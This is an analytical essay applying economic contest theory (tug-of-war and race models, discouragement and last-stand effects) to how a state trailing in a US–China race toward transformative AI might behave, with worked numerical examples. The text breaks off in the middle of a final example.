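# Giving Up or Gambling: How a Trailing State Behaves When a Rival Nears Transformative AI

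## What could a state do when a rival is about to win?

Theorists disagree about what a state does when it falls behind a rival in developing a decisive technology. In contest theory, the branch of economics that studies how much rivals spend to win a prize, a player far behind often stops competing. In theories of war and of risk-taking, a side close to defeat often takes dangerous gambles. The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the United States and China, the two leading countries in the field, may already be in such a contest. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as a sign that the idea of a race has taken hold in Washington.

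Suppose the United States or China concludes that its rival is months away from AI that would settle the balance of power between them. It may be wrong about the date, and the technology may be weaker than either side expects, but it has to act on what it believes. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, treats this moment as one of four phases the rivalry could pass through: both states pursue the technology, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. The state closer to success is the leader, and the other is the trailing state, or the "laggard" in research on contests. Either country could end up trailing, and the report advises Washington to prepare in case China gets the technology first.

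Transformative AI means AI that would change economic and military power on a very large scale. The term has no agreed threshold. Rendall and colleagues think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, could have consequences at least as great as those of the Industrial Revolution. They use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than AGI.

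The trailing state fears the position that transformative AI might give the leader. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) borrows a definition of a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. A lead that only made a country rich or won it one war would not qualify, and neither would dominance that a rival could undo in ten years. Building AGI would not be enough either, because the leader would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and CNAS expects that this could sometimes fail.

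### Five responses

The trailing state can stop competing, keep competing, take a risky shortcut of its own, attack the leader's progress, or bargain.

A state could stop racing, spend the money on submarines or factories instead, and buy or copy the technology once it is cheap. How much it loses by stopping depends on what winning is worth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two competing states with a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0, where coming first brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. In the model's "safe loss", the rival wins, nothing goes catastrophically wrong, and the loser may still enjoy some of the benefits that spill over. That outcome is tolerable if the winner's advantage is close to 0, but if it is close to 1 the loser faces subordination. A state might also stop because it expects the leader's advantage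 to be temporary, and Patell and Guest think America's adversaries could well believe this.

A trailing state could keep competing by adding chips, electricity, researchers and money. It could also copy or steal its rival's technology. Theft counts as competing because a stolen model advances the thief without setting back the rival. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

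A trailing state could also take shortcuts. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the most extreme one, launching an unfinished and unsafe AGI system so that the rival does not deploy first. This is tempting because safety work takes time. Roussel and colleagues treat that work as a tax on capability, since tests and staged releases slow a project down, and they put the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent for a state that races instead of pausing. Outside the AI race itself, Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states that are losing ground might find it attractive to automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

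A trailing state could attack the leader's progress by means ranging from cyberattacks to bombing data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on the threat of such sabotage, called mutual assured AI malfunction. An attack is preventive when the attacker strikes now because it expects to be weaker later. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive war would happen because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not work, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they also note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an accelerating rate.

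The science-fiction reason is already weaker than when they wrote, because both governments now discuss the subject in public. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes that article and also records Trump's statement, a day after a meeting with Xi Jinping, that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's own account of the meeting adds little detail.

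The two states could therefore bargain. They could agree on limits to what either builds, or the leader could promise not to use its advantage to threaten the other's survival. Such a promise is hard to trust because the leader makes it while the two are still roughly matched, but would have to keep it when nobody could punish a breach. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive leader could feign restraint until it held a decisive advantage, then break its word. They are more hopeful where the trailing state is unsure that such an advantage is possible, or that the leader would abuse it, since a modest increase in its confidence might then be enough to keep it from attacking.

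### Effort, risk and sabotage

The two bodies of theory conflict less than they seem to, partly because states can combine these responses and partly because the theories mostly concern different decisions.

In the standard contest model described in *Dynamic Contests* (Konrad 2010), each player chooses only how much effort to make, where effort is any costly input that raises the chance of winning, such as weapons, soldiers, advertising or research. Contest theorists speak of a discouragement effect when a player makes less effort because the gain from catching up would not justify the effort required. Players in this model cannot choose a dangerous project or damage the other side's work, so we cannot use the model to predict whether a discouraged player would do either.

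The claim of desperation, by contrast, is about risk and disruption. To illustrate risk, consider a state that is twelve months behind and can choose between two research programmes that cost the same. The first would certainly close four months of the gap. The second has a one-in-ten chance of closing the whole gap and otherwise closes none of it, for an average of 1.2 months. A state that switches from the first to the second takes more risk without changing its effort. Economists call the choice between a safe course and a risky one a variance choice. Political scientists call taking the risky course "gambling for resurrection" when only a lucky outcome can save the person who decides.

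Sabotage here means setting back a rival's progress instead of advancing one's own. It can cost much less than what it destroys. A state could halve its budget for training advanced models in the same month that it ordered an attack on the leader's data centres. An observer who watched only the budget would wrongly conclude that the state had given up.

These categories overlap somewhat. Sabotage takes some effort and is also a gamble, because the victim may retaliate. An unsafe AI system endangers both the rival and the state that launches it, which is why Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a harm to both. Still, the same trailing state can both spend less and do something reckless, so both predictions can be correct.

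### How theorists describe a contest

Contest theory is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Game theorists assume that each player acts rationally on its own preferences, and they look for equilibria, which are stable outcomes where no player could do better by changing only its own decision.

A long contest consists of a series of smaller ones, which theorists call battles. In AI, a battle might be the competition to train the next generation of models. The rules determine how the battles decide the overall contest, and tennis illustrates two of the main possibilities. A men's final at Wimbledon is a race, in which the first player to win three sets wins the match and sets already won cannot be lost. Konrad writes the position as the number of sets each player still needs, so the match starts at (3,3) and stands at (1,3)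 when the first player leads by two sets to none. A single game becomes a tug-of-war once the players are level at three points each. From there a player must get two points ahead to win, and each point won cancels one that the opponent has won. A tug-of-war can in principle go on for ever, but in one well-known version the laggard stops competing as soon as it falls behind.

The theory also needs a rule for who wins a battle, and two rules are common. Under the first, the player who exerts more effort always wins. Economists call this an all-pay auction because even the loser pays its bid, which here is its effort. The second is a lottery, in which a player's probability of winning equals its own effort divided by the total effort of all players. Under either rule, a player's expected payoff is its probability of winning times the value of the prize, minus its effort.

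Suppose two states compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and one spends $30 billion while the other spends $10 billion. In the all-pay auction, the bigger spender wins and the other loses its $10 billion. In the lottery, the smaller spender has a one in four chance of winning, which is worth $25 billion, so it gains $15 billion on average after subtracting what it spent. The all-pay auction is the better model if resources reliably produce results, and the lottery is better if luck matters a good deal. It is hard to say in advance which one AI development resembles more.

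The value of winning a battle in the middle of a contest depends on everything that follows it. A player's continuation value is what it expects to gain from the rest of the contest, given its current position, minus the effort still to come. The stake in a battle is the difference between the player's continuation value after a victory and after a defeat. If winning the next battle would put a state in a position worth $40 billion and losing would put it in one worth $10 billion, the battle is worth $30 billion to that state, however large the final prize. Theorists usually find these values by starting at the end of the contest, where the prize is known, and working backwards.

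The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period later is worth today. With a factor of 0.9 per year, a prize of $100 billion that arrives in three years is worth about $73 billion now. A government that looks no further than the next election has a low discount factor. Konrad discounts the cost of effort in the same way, so in a long tug-of-war both the prize and the cost of later effort count for less. The loser may receive a smaller prize, nothing, or a negative amount if defeat leaves it worse off than before.

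### The dispute over the finish line

Analysts disagree about whether competition over AI has the kind of end point that a race or tug-of-war has, where one side has won and the other can no longer catch up.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a 2025 scenario study, argues that if the best AI system also produces the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's edge can only grow until it yields a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that this advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find the quietest submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable an enemy's nuclear forces.

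Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reply that military AI is an accumulation of capabilities with no fixed endpoint, and that knowledge leaks. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it kept quiet about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also expect self-improvement to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power. In their view, the leader could secure a lasting victory only by using its temporary advantage to conquer or permanently disable its rival. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, likewise disputes the idea of a single finish line and a single victor. Patell and Guest note that a decisive advantage would require the leader to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation below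 a disastrous level, which is technically very hard.

The o1 episode is good evidence that methods spread when a company sells its best model to the public, but weaker evidence about what happens when a leader keeps its best model to itself and uses it to do the research. The opposing argument also has a gap, because a growing lead in AI does not automatically give the leader the power to disarm a nuclear state.

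The kind of contest that best describes the rivalry depends on what counts as winning. If winning means reaching a milestone, such as building the first system that can take over AI research, the rivalry resembles a race. If it means gaining a large enough lead, a tug-of-war fits better, because each leak narrows that lead. If no point counts as a final win, the rivalry is closer to what Konrad calls an iterated incumbency fight, in which the leader receives a stream of benefits until a challenger takes over.

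The trailing state, however, acts on its own estimate of where the line lies. Patell and Guest observe that a decisive advantage may be impossible, but that fear of one could still raise the risk of a preventive attack. Arbel and Tokson suggest that belief in a race can create one, because each state takes the other's investment as proof of a race and invests more in response.

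## When does a player who is far behind stop competing?

A player that cares only about the prize stops competing when winning one more battle would leave it no better off. In a tug-of-war, this can happen almost as soon as the player falls behind, even with many battles left. *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2005) shows exactly when it happens.

In their model, two players, A and B, move a marker along a line of numbered positions. A wins the prize if the marker reaches 0, and B wins if it reaches the other end. In each period they fight one battle, and the winner moves the marker one step towards its own end. Each battle is an all-pay auction, so the higher spender always wins. Both players know where the marker is, what the prize is worth to each of them, and how heavily they discount the future. If spending depends only on the marker's current position,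 the model has exactly one equilibrium.

### What a single battle is worth

In this model, a player's stake in the battle at position j is the gap between two continuation values, multiplied by the discount factor δ because the marker moves one period later:

A's stake = δ × (A's continuation value at j − 1, minus A's continuation value at j + 1)

B's stake = δ × (B's continuation value at j + 1, minus B's continuation value at j − 1)

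Now suppose a battle is worth 81 to A and 38 to B. B will never spend more than 38, so A could guarantee a win by spending slightly more than that, for a gain of about 43. Hillman and Riley showed in 1989 that in equilibrium A expects to gain exactly this difference and B expects to gain nothing. Both choose their spending at random, because a rival could beat any predictable sum by spending slightly more. A is equally likely to pick any amount between 0 and 38. B spends nothing a little over half the time and otherwise picks the same way A does. B wins a little under a quarter of these battles, but its average spending equals the average value of what it wins.

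This gives a rule for working out the continuation values. The player with the smaller stake in a battle is no better off than if it had conceded. The player with the larger stake gets what it would have gotten by conceding, plus the difference between the two stakes.

### A worked example

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each player, the discount factor is 0.9, and the positions run from 0 to 5. The player with the advantage at a given position is the one for whom the prize would be worth more today if each won all its remaining battles unopposed. At position 2, A needs two more victories, so the prize is worth 81 to A today (100 × 0.9 × 0.9). B needs three, so the prize is worth 72.9 to B. At position 3 these values are reversed. The advantage therefore switches between positions 2 and 3, which Konrad and Kovenock call the tipping states.

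We assume for now that neither player spends anything at the other positions. At position 1, A then wins in the next period, so its continuation value is 90 and B's is zero. At position 4, these values are reversed. At position 3, A has the smaller stake, so it does no better than if it conceded and moved to position 4, where its value is zero. We write v for A's value at position 2. By symmetry, B's value at position 3 is also v.

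From position 2, A can move to position 1, where its value is 90, or to position 3, where its value is zero. Its stake is 0.9 × 90 = 81. B can move to position 3, where its value is v, or to position 1, where its value is zero. Its stake is 0.9v. A's value at position 2 is the difference between the two stakes:

v = 81 − 0.9v, so v = 81 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 42.6

| Position | A's value | B's value | A's stake in the battle | B's stake in the battle | Result |
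|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | – | – | A has won |
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 51.6 | 0 | B does not fight |
| 2 | 42.6 | 0 | 81 | 38.4 | Both fight; A wins 76% of the time |
| 3 | 0 | 42.6 | 38.4 | 81 | Both fight; B wins 76% of the time |
| 4 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 51.6 | A does not fight |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | – | – | B has won |

The table confirms the assumption. At position 1, B's stake is zero because its value is zero at both position 0 and position 2. A need not spend anything either, since the model awards ties to the player with the advantage. In practice, A would presumably spend a token amount to be safe.

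B gives up at position 1, one battle from final defeat, because winning that battle would only take it to a position worth nothing to it. The marker would move to position 2, where A still has the advantage and B can expect to spend as much as it gains. This depends on B losing nothing beyond the prize if it is defeated and on the higher spender always winning, so a penalty for losing or an element of luck could change B's decision.

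B does fight at position 2, even though its value there is also zero, because winning would move the marker to position 3 and give B the advantage. The marker can move back and forth between positions 2 and 3 for some time, but once the player with the advantage wins a battle, its rival never spends again. Starting from position 2, A wins the prize about 81 percent of the time.

With equal prizes and an even number of steps, the contest has a midpoint where the players are level, and they fight only there. Each spends, on average, all it could expect to gain. Whoever loses that battle gives up, however many steps the winner still has to go. Konrad points out that discouragement therefore also makes the battle at the midpoint fiercer, because the winner faces no further resistance.

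### Unequal stakes and patience

Now suppose winning is worth 120 to A and still 100 to B. At position 3, A needs three more victories and B needs only two, but A has the advantage because the discounted prize is worth 87.5 to A and 81 to B. The tipping states move to positions 3 and 4. B now gives up at position 2, where it would have fought if the prizes had been equal.

How far the tipping states move depends on patience. With a discount factor of 0.8, a distant prize loses so much value that distance outweighs A's larger stake, and the tipping states stay at 2 and 3. With a discount factor of 0.95, A has the advantage at every position, and the players fight only at position 4, where B needs one more victory and A needs four. B wins that battle about 49 percent of the time, and if it loses, it never fights again. Konrad and Kovenock prove that as the discount factor approaches 1, the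 player with the larger stake wins without effort from every position except the one next to its rival's finish line. If the prizes are equal, patience does not affect where the tipping states lie.

A difference in costs has the same effect as a difference in stakes. A contest in which the prize is worth 120 to A and 100 to B is equivalent to one in which the prize is worth the same to both, but A pays one-sixth less than B for the same effort. A state with cheaper electricity or better chips would therefore behave as though it valued winning the AI race more.

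In the model, the player with the smaller stake may also concede from the start even when the contest begins level. This happens when the ratio of the larger stake to the smaller is greater than 1 divided by the square of the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the larger stake has to be about 23 percent larger than the smaller one.

Much smaller differences matter in a related game. Hammond (2022), in *On the Trail of Lost Pennies*, analysed a tug-of-war on an endless line in which each battle is a lottery. Equilibria in which spending depends only on position exist only if the two players' stakes differ by no more than about one part in ten thousand. In those equilibria, both players spend heavily around one position, which he calls the battlefield. Away from it, the laggard's spending falls much faster than the leader's, to almost nothing. On a long line with two ends, a change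 in stakes of roughly one part in ten thousand is enough to shift dominance from one player to the other. Hammond (2025), in *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost*, studied a continuous-time version in which these equilibria exist only if the stakes are equal.

I don't expect such fine differences to decide how states behave, since no government can measure what victory is worth to its rival to within 20 percent, let alone one part in ten thousand. Konrad and Kovenock's players know each other's stakes exactly, so they always agree about who should concede. But two governments could each believe they had the advantage, and then both would keep spending.

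### The origin in patent races

Economists first studied discouraged laggards in the 1980s, in models of firms competing for a patent. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) concluded in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a follower should drop out if the leader can guarantee that it will stay ahead until the end. To stay in, the follower needs some hope of becoming the favourite, not just a decent chance of winning. Whether it has that hope depends on the technology and on what each firm can observe of the other's progress.

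*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two players racing to a finishing line. In the model, the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. When competition does affect the winner, it does so only in the first stage. Which player wins depends partly on how much each values the prize, how patient it is, and how efficiently it makes progress.

Two years later, *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added uncertainty about whether research would succeed. In its main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. Konrad and Kovenock describe this as the first formal analysis of a tug-of-war, but say the uncertainty made it too complicated to solve fully. They got their exact solution by removing the uncertainty from each battle.

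The 1987 result implies only that a follower tries less hard than the leader, so the follower could still try quite hard. The stronger 2005 result, that the follower spends nothing, comes from a model in which the higher spender always wins. A trailing state that cut its AI spending by a fifth would fit the 1987 result but contradict the 2005 one.

### Prizes along the way

If the only prize comes at the end, a race discourages the player who is behind much as a tug-of-war does. In *Multi-battle contests*, Konrad and Kovenock (2006) therefore asked what happens if the winner of each battle also receives a smaller prize straight away. This might be knowledge that is useful elsewhere or a way to cut the cost of other products in research, or prize money from a single tournament in tennis or golf.

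With these intermediate prizes, both players compete in every battle, however far apart they are. Suppose that the final prize is worth 100 to each player, each battle carries a prize of 10, and nobody discounts the future:

- When the players are level, the battle is worth 110 to each of them. Each wins half the time, and together they spend 110 on average.
- When one player is a single victory behind, the battle is worth only 10 to it, because drawing level has no value in itself. It is worth 110 to the leader, who would otherwise lose a near-certain victory. The laggard wins less than 5 percent of these battles.
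- When one player is two or more victories behind, the battle is worth 10 to each of them, because the leader will still be ahead if it loses. The laggard wins half the time.

So a player who is two battles behind has a much better chance of winning the next battle than one who is only one behind. Konrad and Kovenock conclude that trailing players can catch up with considerable probability, but this depends on the size of the intermediate prize. In this example, a player two behind has only about a 2 percent chance of drawing level by winning the next two battles. If the intermediate prize were as large as the final one, the chance would be 12.5 percent.

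In this theoretical model, only the winner of the battle receives a prize. In practice, AI developers sell each generation of their systems long before anyone reaches a decisive lead. If a trailing state can earn money or strengthen its army with a second-best system, those benefits give it a reason to keep developing AI, but not to outspend its rival.

The same paper shows that a close race can become very expensive, because money a player has already spent has no bearing on whether the next battle is worth fighting. If two players with nearly equal stakes keep returning to a tie in a race to ten victories, one of them could in the extreme case spend almost ten times what the prize is worth to it. This is very unlikely, but it means that rivals can spend ruinous amounts while the race is close and then spend little once one of them pulls ahead.

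### Is discouragement a general rule?

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that economists have relied on the idea too readily. They examined whether total effort in single-stage contests falls when the players become more unequal. It falls in some common models and rises in others, and the result often depends on how one makes the players unequal.

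In a lottery, total spending can rise even as the two players become more unequal. If the prize is worth 100 to both, they spend 50 between them. If it is worth 120 to one and 80 to the other, the total falls to 48, but if it is worth 150 and 80, the total rises to about 52. In this last case, the weaker player spends about 18, down from 25 when the prize was worth the same to both. We still count that as discouragement because we want to know what the laggard does, not what the two players spend together.

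Another of their examples is more damaging to the general claim. The prize in the lottery is worth 100 to both players, and the leader starts with an advantage equivalent to 10 units of spending. In equilibrium, the leader uses its head start to save money and spends 15. The laggard spends 25, the same as it would in an even contest, so it is not discouraged at all.

I take this to mean that being behind does not by itself discourage a player. In a tug-of-war, the trailing player gives up because it would still have to fight hard battles after drawing level, and a single-stage contest has no later battles. Drugov and Ryvkin accept that an early victory can discourage the loser in a longer contest, but they suspect this result also depends on how one models the battles and the rules. Experiments give their caution some support. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) reports a weaker effect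 than the theory predicts.

### Which rules discourage the laggard?

Recent work has tried to identify which features of a long contest make laggards give up. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) allow for chance in each battle and still find strong discouragement in a tug-of-war. As the leader gets further ahead, its probability of winning the contest approaches one, even if the finish line is still far away.

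They trace much of this to a property called exchangeability, meaning that only the number of past victories matters, not their order. In a tug-of-war, two victories followed by a defeat leave a player in the same position as a victory, a defeat and another victory. An early success therefore keeps its full value for the rest of the contest, and the leader can go on adding to its advantage.

They compare this with a contest in which a player has to win a certain number of battles in a row, and a single defeat wipes out the leader's streak. If the required streak is very long, a laggard that has just lost several battles still has almost an even chance of winning overall, so it keeps fighting.

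Random resets have a similar effect. Suppose each battle in a tug-of-war has some chance of sending the players back to the starting position. Even if this chance is small, the players together spend almost the full value of the prize, provided that winning requires a large enough lead. Deng and colleagues compare these resets to technological upheavals. Nokia led the market for basic mobile phones and Kodak led in photographic film, but smartphones and digital cameras gave their challengers a new chance.

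This is probably the most important qualification for AI. When DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within four months, the leader lost much of its advantage without losing a battle in the ordinary sense. If such episodes happen often enough, a trailing state has good reason to stay in the contest and wait for the next one. But a leak that narrows a gap from twelve months to four is only a partial reset. The result also requires a distant finish line, because if the leader is a few months from a decisive advantage, the next episode may come too late.

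*Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) examines how extra effort by the player who is spending more affects the other player's effort. One of its examples is an election in which interest groups want favours from whoever takes office. As the leading politician spends more, these groups rally behind the likely winner, and the trailing politician's spending achieves less. The trailing politician then has a reason to spend less. If the leader's effort instead makes the trailing player's effort more productive, the trailing player has a reason to spend more. Both effects could occur in AI. A leader could make a rival's spending less productive by buying up scarce chips, or more productive by revealing its methods.

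All these models assume that a player wants to win and stops only if winning costs too much. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give a different reason to stop. They model two firms developing a technology that could destroy both, with a risk that depends on how advanced the leader's technology is. Once the danger is high relative to the profit from further progress, each firm prefers to stop if the other does too. Whether they stop depends on whether each can see that the other has stopped and trusts the other to behave rationally, not on whether one is behind. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which both continue until disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

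## Do luck and a penalty for losing keep the laggard fighting?

In Konrad and Kovenock's tug-of-war, the laggard gives up because the higher spender wins every battle and because losing carries no penalty beyond the lost prize. Either assumption could fail for AI, since an expensive training run can disappoint and a government may expect a rival's victory to leave it much worse off than it is today. Dropping either assumption keeps the laggard in the contest. If luck helps decide each battle, the laggard keeps trying, but less and less as it falls further behind. A penalty for losing can make it try harder as defeat gets closer.

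### When luck decides some battles

Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan (2020), in *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War*, replaced the all-pay auction with a lottery, the rule economist Gordon Tullock popularized. The cost of effort rises with its square, so doubling effort quadruples the cost. The players don't discount the future.

In an all-pay auction, a small bid is wasted whenever the leader bids more, but in the lottery a small effort gives a small chance of winning, and with these costs the first units of effort cost almost nothing. With enough luck, the laggard could win from any position, so every position and every battle is worth something to it. The model has only one equilibrium in which effort depends only on the current position, and in it both players make some effort until the last battle.

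The ratio of the leader's effort to the laggard's follows a simple rule. If the ratio is r at one position and s when the leader is one step further ahead, then

s² × (2s + 1) ÷ (2s + 3) = r² × (3r + 2) ÷ (r + 2)

When the players are level, r is 1 and the right-hand side is 5/3, which gives s ≈ 1.57. Putting 1.57 back in as r gives 2.49, and repeating the step with 2.49 gives 4.00. In the table, 100 is the effort in a level contest, and the last column is for a contest in which a player needs a lead of four to win.

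| Position | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Ratio | Laggard's chance in the next battle | Laggard's chance of winning the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| Leader one ahead | 110 | 70 | 1.57 | 39% | 24% |
| Leader two ahead | 93 | 37 | 2.49 | 29% | 8% |
| Leader three ahead | 60 | 15 | 4.00 | 20% | 2% |

The leader tries a little harder when it first gets ahead, then eases off because the laggard is making less effort. The laggard still wins one battle in five when it is three steps behind, so the lead sometimes shrinks. But the laggard would need a long run of such victories to win the whole contest, and its chance of doing so is only about 2 percent.

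The laggard's spending falls even faster than its effort, because cost rises with the square of effort. A laggard one step behind spends about half what it spent when level. Two steps behind, it spends 86 percent less than when level, and three steps behind, 98 percent less. An observer who saw a state cut its AI budget by 98 percent would say it had given up, even though this model is the standard example of a laggard that never gives up.

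The result depends on the cost of effort as well as on luck. In the plain lottery, each extra dollar buys as much effort as the last. Deng and colleagues' equations for a tug-of-war with luck also cover that case. They imply that the leader outspends the laggard by about 4.4 to one when it is one step ahead, 45 to one at two steps and 4,000 to one at three. A laggard two steps behind spends less than a thousandth of what it spent when level, which is more than zero but in practice the same as giving up.

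Luck and diminishing returns together keep a laggard competing. If the leader's second billion dollars buys much less progress than its first, the laggard can stay close on a smaller budget. If progress rises in proportion to spending, luck alone does little to keep the laggard in the race.

In the model of Karagözoğlu and colleagues, the ratio of efforts depends on the gap between the players, not on how close the leader is to the finish line. A leader that is two steps ahead makes 2.49 times the laggard's effort whether it needs one more victory or twenty. If both states came to believe that a lead of two, rather than four, would be decisive, both would make about 16 percent more effort at any given position, and their ratio would stay the same. The model does not fit a trailing state that grows desperate as its rival nears the finish line.

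With a penalty for losing, the laggard still makes less effort as it falls further behind. Effort depends on the gap between the winner's payoff and the loser's, so adding a penalty of 100 to a prize of 100 has the same effect as doubling the prize. Either change raises each player's effort by 41 percent at every position. The laggard fights harder near defeat only if the model also lets players care about when defeat comes.

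### When defeat costs more than the lost prize

*Continuing Wars of Attrition* (Agastya and McAfee, 2006) returns to the rule that the higher spender always wins, but assigns a positive value to victory, a negative value to defeat, and zero to a contest that nobody ever wins. Equal effort now leaves the marker where it is. Because players discount the future, a player facing certain defeat would prefer it to come later.

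Suppose defeat costs 100 and the discount factor is 0.9. A laggard one step from defeat can expect one of two things:

- If it loses the next battle, it is defeated one period from now, which is a loss of 90 in today's terms.
- If it wins, the marker moves back a step. Even if it then gives up, defeat comes three periods from now, which is a loss of 72.9.

Winning the battle is therefore worth 17.1 to the laggard, even if it has no hope of winning the contest. In general, the most effort a laggard n steps from defeat will put into a battle is (1 − δ²) × δⁿ × the penalty, where δ is the discount factor. The (1 − δ²) is there because a victory postpones defeat by two periods compared with a loss, and the δⁿ because a more distant defeat counts for less. At five steps from defeat, the two-period delay is worth only 11.2.

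That explains why effort rises near the end, but the rise is modest. In the table below, victory is worth 200 to either player, and there are 20 steps between the two finish lines.

| Steps from defeat | Most the laggard will spend | Laggard's average spending | Leader's average spending | Laggard's chance of winning the battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 17% |
| 3 | 13.9 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 15% |
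| 1 | 17.1 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 14% |

Both players again choose their spending at random. One step from defeat, the laggard spends nothing in 72 percent of battles and in the rest picks an amount between 0 and 17.1. Its average spending rises by about a fifth over the last five steps, while the leader's rises by about half. The laggard's chances therefore get worse even though it spends more. This pattern would mean that soldiers die at the highest rate near the end of a war, which Agastya and McAfee concede is implausible for many conflicts.

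The pattern is sharper if winning a battle takes some minimum effort. In an extension of the model with such a minimum, the leader can be the only one spending while defeat is distant, because postponing it is worth less to the laggard than the minimum effort. With a minimum of 15 in the example above, the laggard does nothing three steps from defeat, where delay is worth 13.9 to it, but starts fighting two steps from defeat, where delay is worth 15.4. This version may be more useful for AI, because a state cannot train a competitive model on a very small budget. A trailing state could appear to drop out, then rejoin the contest when its rival was close to winning.

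### Why patience weakens the last effort

The laggard fights to delay defeat, so its effort depends on how much it values delay. With a penalty of 100, the most it will spend one step from defeat falls from 17.1 to about 2 when the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and to about 0.2 at 0.999. A perfectly patient laggard would spend nothing on delay, because it minds a defeat in ten years as much as a defeat tomorrow.

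The discount factor applies to each battle, so the length of a battle also matters. Suppose a government values a payoff next year at 95 percent of the same payoff today, and the two states fight a battle every six months. Winning a battle instead of losing it then delays defeat by a year. For a state one step from defeat, that delay is worth about 4.9 percent of the penalty.

Hammond describes a related result by Häfner and Konrad for team contests in which a different member pays for the fighting at each position. The leading team spends more than the trailing team if the members discount the future only a little, and less if they discount it heavily.

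Even a patient government has reason to value delay, because an outside event, such as an agreement or a change of government in the rival state, could end the contest with no loser. If the chance of such an event is 10 percent in each period, a government that does not discount the future at all should behave as though its discount factor were 0.9. For a state in danger, this seems a more convincing reason than impatience to play for time, but the state has to believe that such an event could happen.

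The penalty for losing still affects who wins when the players are patient. As the discount factor approaches 1, the winner in Agastya and McAfee's model is the player whose victory gives the two players the larger combined payoff. If victory is worth 200 to each player, and one would lose 1,000 if defeated and the other only 100, the player with more to lose has the advantage from almost every position in the contest. It does not need a late burst of effort, because its rival can see that it would not give way.

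### The stalemate

Agastya and McAfee's model can also end in a draw. The 20-step example has a second equilibrium in which neither player spends anything at positions 8 to 12, counting from the laggard's defeat at 0, so a marker at any of those positions stays there forever.

To see why the leader does not push on, suppose the marker is at position 8 and the leader moves it to 7. The laggard can get back to a permanent peace by winning one battle, and it will spend up to 48 to do so. The leader will spend only up to about 13 because it is still far from its prize. The laggard wins this battle 87 percent of the time, and the leader does no better on average than if it had stayed put. Agastya and McAfee call the laggard's effort a "last ditch" attempt to force a draw.

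The laggard is thus willing to spend almost three times as much effort to restore a stalemate as to postpone defeat at the last step. If the marker passes this point, the leader has the larger stake in every remaining battle. A trailing state facing this kind of penalty should make its greatest effort while its rival can still be persuaded to stop, well before the final step.

The same contest also has the equilibrium shown in the table, in which the players fight until one of them wins. At the midpoint, where they are level, each would spend up to 45 on the next battle and expects a net loss of 35. Both would be better off if both stopped, since a draw is worth zero, but a player that stopped alone would be defeated. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, so whether they fight depends on what each expects the other to do.

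Agastya and McAfee call deterrence strong when stalemate is the only equilibrium and weak when a fight to the finish is also an equilibrium. They suggest that weak deterrence could explain why wars sometimes break out when neither side stands to gain. They cite the "peaceful coexistence" of the Cold War and Switzerland's survival among stronger neighbours as possible stalemates.

Peace is easier to sustain if victory is worth less or defeat is worse. Agastya and McAfee represent mutually assured destruction as a victory worth nothing, which makes every position between the finish lines stable. Making effort less burdensome for both sides by the same amount makes peace harder to sustain, because the gains from fighting stay the same while fighting takes less sacrifice.

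### The last stand in a race

In a race, unlike in a tug-of-war, the laggard cannot undo its rival's progress. Gelder (2014), in *From Custer to Thermopylae*, modeled a race with discounting and a penalty for losing, and found that the laggard makes a last stand to avoid the penalty. The leader defends its lead if the laggard threatens to catch up.

A small example with the same features shows how the two kinds of behaviour can both occur in the same race. Two players compete to be the first to win three battles, and the higher spender wins each battle. The prize and the penalty are both 100, and the discount factor is 0.9.

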